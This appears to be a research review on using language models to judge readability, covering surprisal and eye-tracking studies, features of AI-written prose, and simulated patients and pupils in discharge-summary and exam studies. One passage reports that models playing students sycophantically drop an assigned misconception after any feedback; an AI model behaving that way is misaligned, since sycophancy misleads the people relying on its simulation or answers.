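Surprisal is the best measure overall, but its lead over simpler measures is less impressive. Word length predicts reading speed about as well and doesn't require a language model. Surprisal is better at predicting regressions, when readers' eyes move back to earlier text.

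In *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues (2026) used a model that predicts eye movements to steer a language model towards writing easier or harder text. They then had native and non-native speakers read the results in front of an eye tracker. The texts were easier or harder as intended, both in reading times and in the readers' own ratings. The changes in reading came mostly from features that affect how people process single words, which also points to the importance of individual words. Ratings and reading behaviour can therefore change together, at least when texts are deliberately made to differ in reading ease.

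As language models have improved at predicting the next word, their surprisal has become worse at explaining how people read. Oh and Linzen (2026) argue that current models predict words much better than human readers can. A model trained on thousands of leaflets, for example, may predict the name of a blood thinner with near certainty when a patient would not expect it at all. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, found relatively little leakage of the test texts into the models' training data and concluded that such leakage doesn't explain the trend.

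Gruteke Klein and colleagues found the same decline when they compared different texts, but almost no decline when they compared two versions of one text. The choice of model therefore matters less for someone revising a draft.

### Where next-word prediction stops explaining reading

Some sentences are hard to read for reasons that surprisal doesn't capture well. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied sentences that lead readers to a wrong interpretation, such as "The suspect sent the file deserves further investigation after the murder trial." Most people take "sent" as the main verb until they reach "deserves". The study compared each difficult sentence with a clear version, made in this case by adding "who was" before "sent".

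The researchers recorded the eye movements of 368 native speakers at four American universities and collected 409 sets of surprisal values from many kinds of language model. For each set, they used 40 ordinary sentences from news and fiction to estimate how much reading time increases with each bit of surprisal, then applied that rate to the difficult sentences. If the difficulty comes entirely from how unpredictable the words are, the same rate should predict the extra reading time there too.

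It worked only while readers kept moving forward. The figures below show how much more difficult misleading sentences were than their clear versions, averaged over three types of misleading sentence. The key word is the one where the misreading becomes apparent, such as "deserves".

| Extra difficulty | People | Closest model prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the key word, if the eyes then move on | 17 ms | 12 ms |
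| Regressions from the key word | 92% more | 8% more |
| Regressions from the word after it | 102% more | 21% more |
| Time to get past the key word, if the eyes go back | 313 ms | 29 ms |
| Time to get past the word after it, if the eyes go back | 584 ms | 29 ms |

A slightly wrong conversion rate can't explain the shortfall. On a generous estimate, each bit of surprisal adds 12.4 milliseconds of rereading. For the word after the key word, the low end of the human estimate is 441 milliseconds in one analysis and 419 in another. Even 419 milliseconds would require a difference of about 34 bits between the two sentences, but the model with the highest conversion rate assigned no word in the experiment more than 25 bits.

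A curved relationship between surprisal and reading time wouldn't help either. When readers went back to earlier words, words with a surprisal of 12 to 15 bits were associated with about 0.8 seconds of reading in ordinary sentences and 1.8 seconds in misleading ones, so no rule based on surprisal alone can predict both times. Timkey and colleagues conclude that surprisal accounts for the routine work of reading but not the effort of noticing and repairing a misreading. Larger models did worse, and models with built-in memory limits did no better.

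In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues dispute the more general conclusion. They point out that the models may differ from people in what they expect next, and they offer a proof of concept that a neural model's surprisal can account for such effects. The theory could therefore still be right, but surprisal from an ordinary model will still underestimate how hard these sentences are to read. In the leaflet, such a model would treat "After you stop the tablets stay in your blood" as only slightly difficult, although it may be the one sentence that patients have to start again.

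### Do recent models write in ways that slow readers down?

If models find some constructions easier than people do, they may also write them more often. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, counted features that earlier experiments had linked to slower or more effortful reading. With examples from an imaginary leaflet, they include:

- object relative clauses without "that" ("the dose the nurse gave you")
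- nouns turned into verbs ("calendar your next blood test")
- things doing what only people or animals usually do ("the tablets want an empty stomach")
- three or more nouns in a row ("blood thinner dose chart")
- long gaps between words that belong together, such as a subject and its verb
- pairs of neighbouring words that never occur in a reference collection of human writing

Researchers collected chats, coding sessions and school essays from 14 models. Five were small open models, and nine, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were at or near the frontier in September 2026. All nine used rare word pairs and described things as agents more often than human writers did. In conversation, most of the nine also put related words further apart and used more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that".

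The comparison with human writing is weaker than it sounds. For word pairs and things-as-agents, it comes only from the essays, and the human essays were by American pupils in grades 6 to 12. Clark and colleagues kept only the pupils' better essays but didn't ask the models to write like pupils, so some of the difference may be between adult and teenage prose. The benchmark for the conversations was film and television subtitles, which are also an imperfect match for someone asking a chatbot about renting a flat.

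A second comparison avoids this problem. The researchers machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps roughly the same meaning but replaces the wording. If a construction becomes rarer after the round trip, the model could have used more ordinary wording. Most of the features did become rarer, especially in chats and coding sessions. This can't be explained entirely by the fact that translation tends to replace any wording with common phrases, because the features' frequency changed little in text from the small Llama models and the untuned version of Olmo, another open model. Among the Olmo models, the effect was larger in the version trained to follow instructions than in the untuned one, and largest in the version trained to reason.

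Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception to the trend. It scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, although the difference was clear in only eight.

### The length-penalty experiment

Clark and colleagues suspect that training is responsible. Developers increasingly train models on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer and no person has to understand the explanation. If the space for text is also limited, dense writing pays. They tested part of this idea on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. The reward for each sentence was:

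Reward = correctness × format − λ × length

Correctness and format are each 1 or 0, length is the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model produces), and λ is the penalty per token. "The book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote" are equally correct, but the second is one token longer. With λ at 0.03, a correct nine-token sentence scores 0.73 and a correct ten-token sentence scores 0.70.

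Some runs also penalized drift from the original model, with strength β. In theory, training then multiplies the odds of the short version by e^(λΔ/β), where Δ is the number of tokens saved. With even starting odds and β = 0.04, the short version's share should rise to about 68% at λ = 0.03 and 92% at λ = 0.1.

The preference for short versions rose with λ in both set-ups. Without the second penalty, even the smallest λ made the model drop "that" more than 98% of the time in the constructions it was trained on. People instead choose according to context, and tend to keep "that" when the words after it are hard to predict. The habit also spread to similar phrases outside the training, such as "sure (that)" and "so (that)". Of four unrelated constructions, only one shifted towards its shorter version ("the old house's roof" rather than "the roof of the old house"), and only without the second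 penalty.

The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar even when nobody asks for terse prose. It doesn't show that the new sentences are harder to read, and "gave his wife a gift", one of the short forms the penalty rewarded, surely isn't. The researchers couldn't observe the companies' own training, so the experiment doesn't show that this training has the same effect.

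Clark and colleagues counted features of texts without testing readers, and relied on earlier experiments to link those features to reading effort. That link may be weaker in whole articles than in sentences written for experiments. Gruteke Klein and colleagues found that a measure based on the distance between related words had a correlation with reading speed of only 0.03 on sentences and 0.02 on paragraphs. The concern about rare word pairs is better supported, because their rarity is close to what surprisal measures.

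### Ease is not understanding

The main objection to judging texts by eye movements is that people can read a text easily and still misunderstand it. Gruteke Klein and colleagues accept this, but reply that comprehension tests don't measure effort, and people can understand two texts equally well after working much harder on one of them. They present reading ease as a supplement to comprehension tests and ratings.

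Their earlier version went further, calling reading ease the core of readability and comprehension a possible by-product. In support, it quoted Rudolf Flesch, the inventor of several readability formulas, who wrote in 1948 that children's test answers were not the best measure. He would have preferred data on how easily adults read a passage and how much it interested them, but nobody had collected any.

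How much reading ease matters depends on the text and the reader. It matters to someone who has to get through a long contract or reads in a second language. For a one-page patient leaflet, saving a few seconds matters much less than whether the patient takes the right dose. Low surprisal can even be a bad sign, because readers learn little from a sentence they could have predicted. If patients expect to make up for a missed dose by taking two tablets, the instruction not to do so will surprise them, and they may need to read it more slowly.

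## Can a model playing a layperson predict what people understand?

A simulated reader would be most useful to a hospital if it could predict which instructions patients will misunderstand. The most direct test so far is Ma and colleagues' study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (October 2026). On factual questions about discharge summaries, all four models' answers differed from people's by more than the answers of two random halves of the same human group differed from each other. The gap was typically about twice as large. But many of the questions ask people whether they know something without checking that they do, so the study is better evidence of what people say they understand than of what they understand.

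### Four summaries and ten questions

A discharge summary describes what happened to a patient in hospital and what the patient should do after leaving. Ma and colleagues took four summaries from a database of anonymised hospital records, one for each combination of short or long and simple or difficult. One includes instructions for a patient with an ulcer to take a new medicine until the follow-up visit. Another lists symptoms for which the patient should call the doctor.

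An earlier version of the study, *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), prints the texts. The ulcer note, classed as short, has 34 words, and the list of symptoms, classed as long, has 35. If participants saw exactly these texts, the study can't show much about the effect of length.

Each of the 99 participants read three of the summaries and answered ten questions about each, looking back at the text if they wanted. Eight questions were factual, such as "Do you know your diagnosis?" The other two asked how clear and how difficult they found the summary.

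The models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6) received a persona prompt, then the same summaries and questions. The personas varied in age, sex, ethnicity, education, and how often they saw a doctor or went to an emergency room. Each model answered each question ten times per persona, giving only the letter of the option it chose. Ma and colleagues then compared matching groups of personas and people, such as all the personas with little education and the 48 people without a college degree.

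The personas only roughly matched the people. They were aged 25, 45 or 65, while 59 of the 99 people were under 35 and only one was 65 or older. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that people imagining at home that they are patients don't have the stress and symptoms of someone who has just left intensive care.

### Two measures of distance

The study uses two measures of how far a model's answers are from people's. Suppose ten people and a model, sampled ten times, say how clear a leaflet is:

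| | Very clear | Somewhat clear | Not clear at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Model | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The modal error is the number of steps between people's most common answer and the model's. Here it is 1. The model's score is the average error over all the questions. This measure ignores everyone outside the largest group, so a model that always answered "very clear" would get a perfect 0 on this question, even though half the people chose another answer.

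The expected distance uses all the answers. It is the average number of steps between a randomly chosen human answer and a randomly chosen model answer:

Expected distance = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ qⱼ |i − j|

where pᵢ is the share of people who chose option i and qⱼ is the share of the model's answers that chose option j. In the example it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7.

A less obvious flaw in this measure is that the model that says "somewhat clear" every time looks closer to people than a second group of people who also split 5, 3 and 2. That second group's expected distance from the first would be 0.82, because the people within each group disagree. Something like this seems to happen in the study. When Sonnet 4.5 played educated readers, its expected distance on perception questions was 0.85, while two halves of the educated readers were 0.93 apart.

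Both measures also assume that the options have an order. That makes sense for clarity, but not for four of the eight factual questions. One of these offers "avoid fruit", "avoid strenuous exercise", "others" and "I don't know", and the number of steps between those answers depends only on how the researchers arranged them.

### How far the models were from people

The article's text and tables disagree on some figures. These are the modal errors from its tables, for readers without a college degree ("less educated") and with one:

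| | Factual, less educated | Factual, more educated | Perception, less educated | Perception, more educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 1.63 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 1.38 | 1.13 |
| Two halves of the people | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.65 |

In the factual columns, the models' errors are 1.5 to 2.4 times the split-half baseline. They also exceed it when Ma and colleagues group people by sex or by use of health care. The baseline is quite lenient because only about 36 of the less educated participants read any one summary, which leaves about 18 people in each half.

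The perception results are more erratic because they rest on only eight questions, two for each summary. Most of the errors are well above the baseline, but two are below it. GPT-5.2's answers differed less from women's answers (0.50) than the answers of two halves of the women differed from each other (0.59). The same was true of Opus 4.6 for people who often see a doctor (0.38 against 0.80). With so few questions, both results could easily be due to chance.

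Ma and colleagues' tables only partly support their conclusion that models consistently simulate factual answers better than perceptions. Modal error was smaller on perception questions in 10 of 28 comparisons across the four models, including six of the seven groups for Sonnet 4.5. Expected distance was smaller on factual questions in 27 of the 28, but people also disagree more about clarity and difficulty, which raises that measure even for a perfect simulator.

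### Do models match educated readers better?

Ma and colleagues also report that every model matched more educated people better on factual questions. If so, a model's advice to a hospital would be least reliable for the readers who most need help. The next table shows the error for less educated readers minus the error for more educated ones, so a positive number means the model matched more educated readers better. The last row, calculated from the baselines, shows the same difference when half of each human group is compared with the other half.

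| | Factual, modal error | Factual, expected distance | Perception, modal error | Perception, expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.88 | +0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.03 | −0.06 | +0.13 | −0.13 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.19 | +0.04 | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| GPT-4.1 | +0.13 | +0.05 | +0.25 | −0.08 |
| Two halves of the people | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.27 | 0.00 |

The models matched educated people better on modal error for factual questions, but the gaps are tiny. With 32 factual questions, a gap of 0.03 amounts to one extra step on one question. Excluding people with some college education from the less educated group changed the models' agreement with that group by about as much. Two of the four models matched the less educated group better on expected distance. Educated people also agreed with each other slightly more than less educated people did, so even a good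 simulator might match them better.

The one large gap is Sonnet 4.5's 0.88 on perception questions. When it played someone with little education, Sonnet usually rated the summaries somewhat clear or not clear, and somewhat difficult, whichever summary it was given. The most common answer among real people without a degree was "very clear" for three of the four summaries and "somewhat easy" for all four. The gap seems to arise because Sonnet associates less schooling with more trouble reading. But education made little difference to people's answers in this sample, since the two education groups gave the same most common answer to 33 of the 40 questions.

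In *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation*, Panda (2026) warns of the same problem with charts. People's skill at reading charts is only weakly related to their education, but a model playing someone with low skill may draw on stereotypes about poorly educated people.

Sonnet's pessimistic answers could still be useful if the people who answered "very clear" had in fact misunderstood the summary. The study can't show whether they had, because four of the eight factual questions, including the one about the diagnosis, offer only "yes", "I don't know" and "not provided" as answers. The form asked people who answered "yes" to type in what they knew, but the published comparison uses only the option they chose. According to *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, earlier research shows that patients often misunderstand discharge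 instructions and may be unaware of it, so someone could honestly answer "yes" to the diagnosis question and be wrong.

### "I don't know" and "Not provided"

Ma and colleagues report that all four models chose "I don't know" and "Not provided" less often than people did, and overestimated how easily patients find information. Their main example is a set of questions about medicines, diagnosis and side effects. On three of the summaries, 54–87% of people chose "Not provided", while Sonnet 4.5 almost always chose option B, which they describe as "Yes, identified". They call this pattern "identification optimism".

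This example is doubtful because the article's methods section and the preprint both list the options in the order "Yes", "I don't know", "Not provided". If that order is right, option B was "I don't know", and Sonnet expressed too much uncertainty instead of too little.

An answer of "not provided" is also a poor sign of confusion, because those three summaries, as printed in the preprint, never state a diagnosis. People who gave that answer had read the text correctly, and a model that gave it would be correct as well as matching real readers.

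The largest mismatch in the factual questions is probably an artefact too, caused by how people's answers were counted. When asked which symptoms should prompt a call to the doctor, Sonnet always chose "all of the above", while people's answers were 34% fever, 33% chest pain and 32% shortness of breath. People could tick several boxes, and each tick counted as one vote. If nearly everyone had ticked all three, the votes would split almost exactly this way, and people and the model would agree. Ma and colleagues instead read the split as people picking out particular symptoms. Three more of the seven worst mismatches come from another question where people could choose several answers but the models had to reply with one letter.

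A question about whether the summary prescribed anything besides medication provides better evidence of overestimation. For two summaries, Sonnet always answered yes, while 50–80% of people chose "Not provided". One includes instructions for physical therapy and the other mentions a dressing, so Sonnet may have counted things that most people didn't regard as prescriptions. There is similar evidence on perceived difficulty in the preprint, where about 30% of people found the summary about a splint somewhat or extremely difficult, but GPT-4 never chose either answer.

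Ma and colleagues suggest that the models extract information that a general reader would miss, and that the instruction to reply with one letter kept them from hedging. The second explanation is weak for questions where "I don't know" was a lettered option. Agreement with people also varied widely by model. On the four questions with "Yes", "I don't know" and "Not provided" as options, Opus 4.6's most common answer matched people's 83% of the time, and Sonnet 4.5's only 24%.

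The first explanation is plausible because models have the same trouble on proper reading tests. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) reports that leading models told to act like fifth-graders still easily answer questions that challenge real pupils.

### What step-by-step reasoning changed

In a smaller test, Ma and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 explain how the person would interpret the summary before choosing an answer. They chose two cases where the models had differed most from people, and collected 13 answers per question with and without this reasoning. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

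| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, factual questions on the ulcer note | 0.085 | 0.029 |
| Sonnet 4.5, perception questions on the splint summary | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| GPT-5.2, perception questions on the splint summary | 0.189 | 0.154 |

GPT-5.2's result on the factual questions changed by less than 1%. Sonnet's large improvement is hard to interpret because the calculation pools the answer letters from eight different questions. If a model wrongly answers A to one question and B to another, and people do the reverse, the pooled letters match perfectly. Reasoning also reversed Sonnet's answer to one question, from choosing B 77% of the time to choosing A 77% of the time.

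Reasoning also didn't make the models' answers to the perception questions as varied as people's. About 23% of people's answers were C or D, the less favourable options, but neither model ever chose them, with or without reasoning. Those answers matter most to a hospital because they come from readers who are struggling.

### The 88% figure

The preprint tested one older GPT-4 model against 96 people. On the factual questions, the model's highly educated persona agreed with educated people 88% of the time. The figure for the less educated persona was 72%. Ma and colleagues wrote in the abstract that models given a patient's educational background "deliver accurate and actionable medical guidance 88% of the time", but the model didn't give anyone guidance.

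*Simulating the Patient's Perspective* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the version submitted to the journal in December 2025, still describes the 88% in its abstract as accuracy in interpreting medical information. It also reports 97% for male personas and 44% for female personas.

The difference between the sexes must come mainly from the model, not the people. In the published article, whose participants appear to be nearly the same as the preprint's, men and women gave the same most common answer to 35 of the 40 questions. If the model had answered identically as a man and as a woman, its agreement with the two groups could have differed on at most five questions. Agreement instead fell from 97% to 44% of the 32 factual questions, a difference of 17 questions, so the model must have changed at least 12 answers when its persona changed sex. It is also unclear which group is which, because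 the preprint counts 58 men and 35 women and the published article counts the reverse.

The published article omits all three percentages. With four newer models, ten samples per question and more detailed personas, the difference between the sexes on factual questions is at most 0.13 steps. The earlier result probably reflects one model's sensitivity to its prompt more than how well models simulate men and women.

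### What a persona leaves out

In the study, two people from the same education group gave the same answer only a little over half the time. This may be partly because they differed in what they already knew about the subject, which personas like these leave out. A 65-year-old who left school at sixteen may have taken blood thinners for ten years or never have heard of them.

*Know Your Audience* measured how much this matters in three experiments with people. In the first, 199 online workers each read summaries of three scientific papers. The summaries came in three versions. An expert wrote one for a high school student and one for a college-educated adult, and the other used sentences from the paper itself. On a five-point scale, people who had never heard of a topic rated the high school version 1.49 points easier to read than the paper's own sentences, and were 1.16 points more confident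 that they understood it.

People who knew the topic well found the three versions about equally easy, but they skipped about 0.7 more sections, out of five, in the simplest one. Across the experiments, people most often skipped the section on the study's limitations. The result for knowledgeable readers is tentative because only 26 of the 597 ratings came from them. The experiments also recorded people's confidence in their understanding without testing their comprehension. Even so, the results suggest there may be no single clearest version for a simulated "general reader" to pick.

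*ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, did test comprehension. Fifty people without medical training read three expert-written summaries of medical studies. For three other studies, they first asked a chatbot questions, and it then wrote each of them a summary based on those questions. They scored higher on comprehension questions after the personalised summaries than after the expert-written ones.

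The personal summaries may not account for all of the improvement, because everyone read the expert-written summaries first and people may have learned a good deal from the chat. But each reader had told the chatbot what they wanted to know, which is information a persona prompt usually lacks.

### Simulated patients as examinees

Some benchmarks already use simulated patients to grade medical explanations. In *DischargeSim* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025), one model plays a clinician and explains a discharge plan to another model playing a patient. The patient then takes a multiple-choice exam, and the benchmark uses the score to measure how well the clinician explained the plan. Across 18 models in the clinician's role, the simulated patients answered between 53% and 85% of the questions correctly.

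Yao and colleagues' human check covered a different part of the benchmark. Two clinicians compared pairs of outputs from the model playing the clinician in 49 cases. An LLM judge preferred the same output as the clinicians 80% of the time, and the clinicians agreed with each other 86% of the time. This supports using the judge to compare explanations, but it doesn't show that a real patient would get the same exam questions right.

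*DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) is larger and more carefully designed. It has 320 cases, and its simulated patients vary in personality, education, health literacy and memory for their medical history. After the conversation, each patient answers six open questions about the plan. Before the questions, Jang and colleagues remove the diagnosis and other clinical details from the patient's persona, so that the answers can't be copied from it. GPT-5.5 did best of the eight models tested as the educator, with a comprehension score of 0.72 out of 1.

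The simulated patient can refer to the whole conversation when it answers, whereas a real patient has to remember it. Yao and colleagues cite research in which 40–80% of patients soon forgot or misunderstood their discharge information. The score also depends heavily on the persona's personality. With GPT-5.5 as educator, it fell from 0.80 for neutral patients to 0.53 for distrustful ones, and every other educator also did worst with distrustful patients. Real distrustful patients may well learn less, but the benchmark can't show whether the drop matches theirs or comes from how Llama 3.3 70B, which played the patients, portrays distrust.

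Two emergency physicians talked to 48 of the simulated patients and rated the portrayals. On each of five criteria, including education level and health literacy, they agreed at least 91% of the time that the portrayal was appropriate. Physicians also graded comprehension answers from 25 cases, and the LLM judge's grades agreed moderately well with theirs. Both checks concern the simulation itself, and Jang and colleagues state that they haven't validated the benchmark against real patient education. They call the comprehension score a proxy and recommend the benchmark only for screening models before human evaluation.

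Physicians' approval of individual portrayals is also weak evidence that a group of simulated patients is realistic, because a physician could find each patient believable without noticing how alike they are. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared 17 models playing psychiatric patients with real people who had filled in the same symptom questionnaires. Among respondents with the same total score, the simulated patients' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real people's. On most questionnaires, the simulated patients reported nearly every symptom at a middling level.

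## Can a simulated reader be made to know as little as a real one?

So far, a simulated reader can only partly be made to know as little as a real one. Telling a model to act like someone who knows little usually barely changes its answers. Listing exactly what the person can't do helps more, as does making the model answer from a patchy memory of the text and letting it say "I don't know". A panel of simulated readers built in this way can get about as many questions right as a panel of people, but the two panels often get different questions right.

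Simulated people answer correctly more often than the people they represent, a problem researchers call hyper-accuracy. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) reports it in a study where OpenAI's models completed records of experiments with named participants, such as "Ms. Olson". In three classic experiments, the larger models' results were more like those of real people. The fourth experiment asked general-knowledge questions with numerical answers, on which real people's guesses vary widely. With three of the newest models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, at least half of the simulated people gave exactly the right figure, even for the melting point of aluminium (660 °C).

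Older models didn't do this, so Aher and colleagues suspected that it came from the training that makes models more truthful, though they didn't test that explanation. They also asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old thinking about a trip to the moon. In the story, the child divides 238,900 miles by 60 miles an hour and gets 3,982 hours.

Later studies found the same problem in school tests. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested 11 models on 489 questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), an assessment of American pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12. Without further instructions, the strong models beat the average pupil in every grade. Telling the models which grade to imitate changed their scores, but no combination of model and prompt matched the average pupil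 across subjects and grades.

### What happens when a model plays a weak student

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 21 models answer exam questions with no assigned role and then in the role of a weak, average or strong student. The questions came from a Cambridge reading test for learners of English, the American medical licensing exam and the SAT, a US college admission test. GPT-5 got 95.8% of the Cambridge questions right with no role and 95.7% as a weak student. The role changed accuracy by less than one percentage point for most models.

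Questions that people find hardest are often easy for models. In the medical exam, more than 90% of the models solved 70% of the questions in the hardest third for medical students. A panel of such models would miss most of the places where real readers go wrong.

Li and colleagues also showed the models the correct answers and asked how hard people would find each question. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.28 with the real difficulty. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, and the newer GPT-5 reached only 0.34. Averaging GPT-5's predictions across the student roles raised its correlation to 0.47. The researchers attributed this gain to averaging out noise, because no single role helped reliably.

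The prompts in this study were deliberately brief and didn't describe what a weak student gets wrong. The results therefore show only that the label "weak student" isn't enough to make a model imitate one. A model might still do so if the prompt described those mistakes.

Near-perfect scores can also have two causes, which need different remedies. Suppose a hospital wants to know how many patients realise that ibuprofen is risky with their blood thinner. A model may use its own knowledge of the risk even when it plays someone who has never heard of it. Or it may correctly estimate that 60% of patients know about the risk, but give the most likely answer every time it plays a patient, so that all 100 simulated patients get the question right instead of about 60.

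### Knowledge a model can't set aside

The best test of the first cause is *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026). They had versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 play people with little knowledge of a field and rate obscure products, substances and organisations from 1 to 7. They paired each real item with an invented one that had a similar name, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk, a fibre supplement. They told the models that the person had never heard of the item, so a model that set its knowledge aside should have rated the real and invented items about equally.

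When asked directly, the simulated people never claimed to know a real item, but their ratings apparently reflected facts about the items, not just a preference for names that look real. Real items with favourable facts on record scored 0.32 points higher than their twins, an effect that appeared in all five models. Household chemicals with unfavourable facts on record scored 0.57 points lower than their twins.

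Familiarity seems to matter too, since real brands with unfavourable records still scored 0.63 points higher than invented ones. The effects are modest on a seven-point scale, and Lee and colleagues had no human ratings for comparison. The real and invented names also weren't perfectly matched, so people who have never heard of psyllium husk might still prefer it to "Psyllyer humb". Even so, a simulated patient who says "I've never heard of this drug" may be rating the leaflet with full knowledge of the drug.

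Some models can avoid using information when they can identify what to ignore. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026), models played characters who couldn't hear or understand part of a conversation, such as a sentence in Spanish. Eleven open models used that part in most of their replies, but most of the six proprietary models used only what the character could know. This is probably easier than ignoring a fact from training, because the Spanish sentence is in the prompt and the model can identify it as something to ignore.

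Conversation makes the problem worse. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) describes models playing students with a particular misconception. The models could reason convincingly from the misconception at first, but after any feedback, even if it didn't address the error, they tended to drop it and solve the problem from their own knowledge. Similarly, a simulated patient who asks a nurse a question may get the answer from the model's memory instead of from the nurse.

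One possible remedy is a second model that limits which facts the first can use. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) outlines a supervisor that estimates how likely someone with a given background is to know a fact, and accepts answers that rely on the fact with that probability. If 30% of patients know about ibuprofen, about 30% of simulated patients could use that knowledge. The researchers are still exploring the idea, and it works only if the supervisor's estimates are accurate.

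### Answers bunched on the likeliest option

*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), shows that answers can be too uniform without being too accurate. The researchers compared 536 pupils who had taken a 15-question test on subtracting fractions with 536 simulated pupils from each of eight model set-ups. They put everyone on one scale of ability, on which the real pupils average 0 with a standard deviation of 1:

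| | Average ability | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Real pupils | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 1.40 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, with reasoning | 1.35 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | −0.29 | 0.27 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | −0.56 | 0.23 |

DeepSeek and Gemini are better at fractions than real pupils. Qwen and Mistral are slightly worse, but their simulated pupils are nearly as alike as DeepSeek's. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only five different patterns of answers in 536 attempts, while the real pupils produced 267. Of Gemini's attempts, 64% were entirely correct. Some similarity was to be expected, since every simulated pupil received the same instruction to predict a typical examinee's answers.

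The simplest treatment is temperature scaling, which flattens a model's probabilities. If pᵢ is the probability of option i and T is the temperature, the new probability is

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 94%, 4%, 1% and 1%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes these to about 71%, 15%, 7% and 7%. The simulated panel now makes more mistakes, but the options keep the same order. If most people who get the question wrong choose the third option, no temperature above zero will make it the model's most common wrong answer.

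*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) tested whether adjusting the temperature of 18 open models made their answers more like those of people taking reading, history and economics tests. Before the adjustment, the larger models were far too confident. Afterwards, their mistakes were more frequent but not much more like human ones. Only a few very large models, on one set of reading questions, clearly beat a baseline that gave every correct answer the same probability and split the rest evenly among the wrong answers. Even these results are a best case, because the researchers chose the best temperature for each model and set of questions using the same human answers they then tested against.

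Another approach is to ask the model how a group's answers would be distributed, instead of asking it many times for one person's answer. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared the two on survey questions. The distributions were closer to people's answers, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.011 to 0.023, compared with 0.056 to 0.090 for single answers. More detailed personas seem to help less. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), models given richer descriptions of the people they were simulating still gave a narrower range of answers than people did.

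### Spelling out what someone doesn't know

Zhou and colleagues had much better results when they told the model what each pupil could and couldn't do. They broke the fractions test into five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number. Each pupil either had or lacked each skill, which made 2⁵ = 32 profiles possible. For example, a pupil might be able to subtract simple fractions but not to borrow. With randomly chosen profiles, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 133 patterns of answers instead of five. For Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning, the overlap between simulated and real ability rose from 0.36 to 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match.

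So at least some models can withhold a skill if the prompt names it. But DeepSeek with reasoning still scored 2.8 points too high out of 15 when it played pupils with a given profile, and Qwen 27B hardly scored above the human average even when it played pupils with all five skills. Fraction subtraction is also an unusually well-defined subject that researchers have studied for decades. Nobody has a comparable list of what patients do and don't know about blood thinners, and making one would require asking patients.

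Broader descriptions can work if the aim is only to rank questions by difficulty. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated classes of 300 pupils at four skill levels, using NAEP's descriptions of each level, and had them answer 631 maths questions. When the researchers combined three models, the share of simulated pupils who got a question right correlated with the real share at 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12. Asking models what percentage of pupils would succeed gave correlations close to zero.

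The three models were from the Gemma family and got only 72–83% of the questions right themselves. Stronger models generally simulated pupils less well, perhaps because they seldom missed the questions that real pupils miss. But weaker models didn't always simulate pupils well either. Llama 3 8B got 81% right, and its simulated classes had correlations of only 0.42 to 0.44.

The simulated pupils' mistakes also matched real pupils' mistakes poorly. The two groups had the same most popular wrong answer on only 31–47% of questions. Chance is 25–33%, because there are three or four wrong options to choose from, so the worst models did no better than guessing. Acquaye and colleagues put chance at 20–25%, which counts the correct answer as an option. A hospital needs to know which mistake patients will make, because forgetting a tablet and taking two need different corrections to the leaflet.

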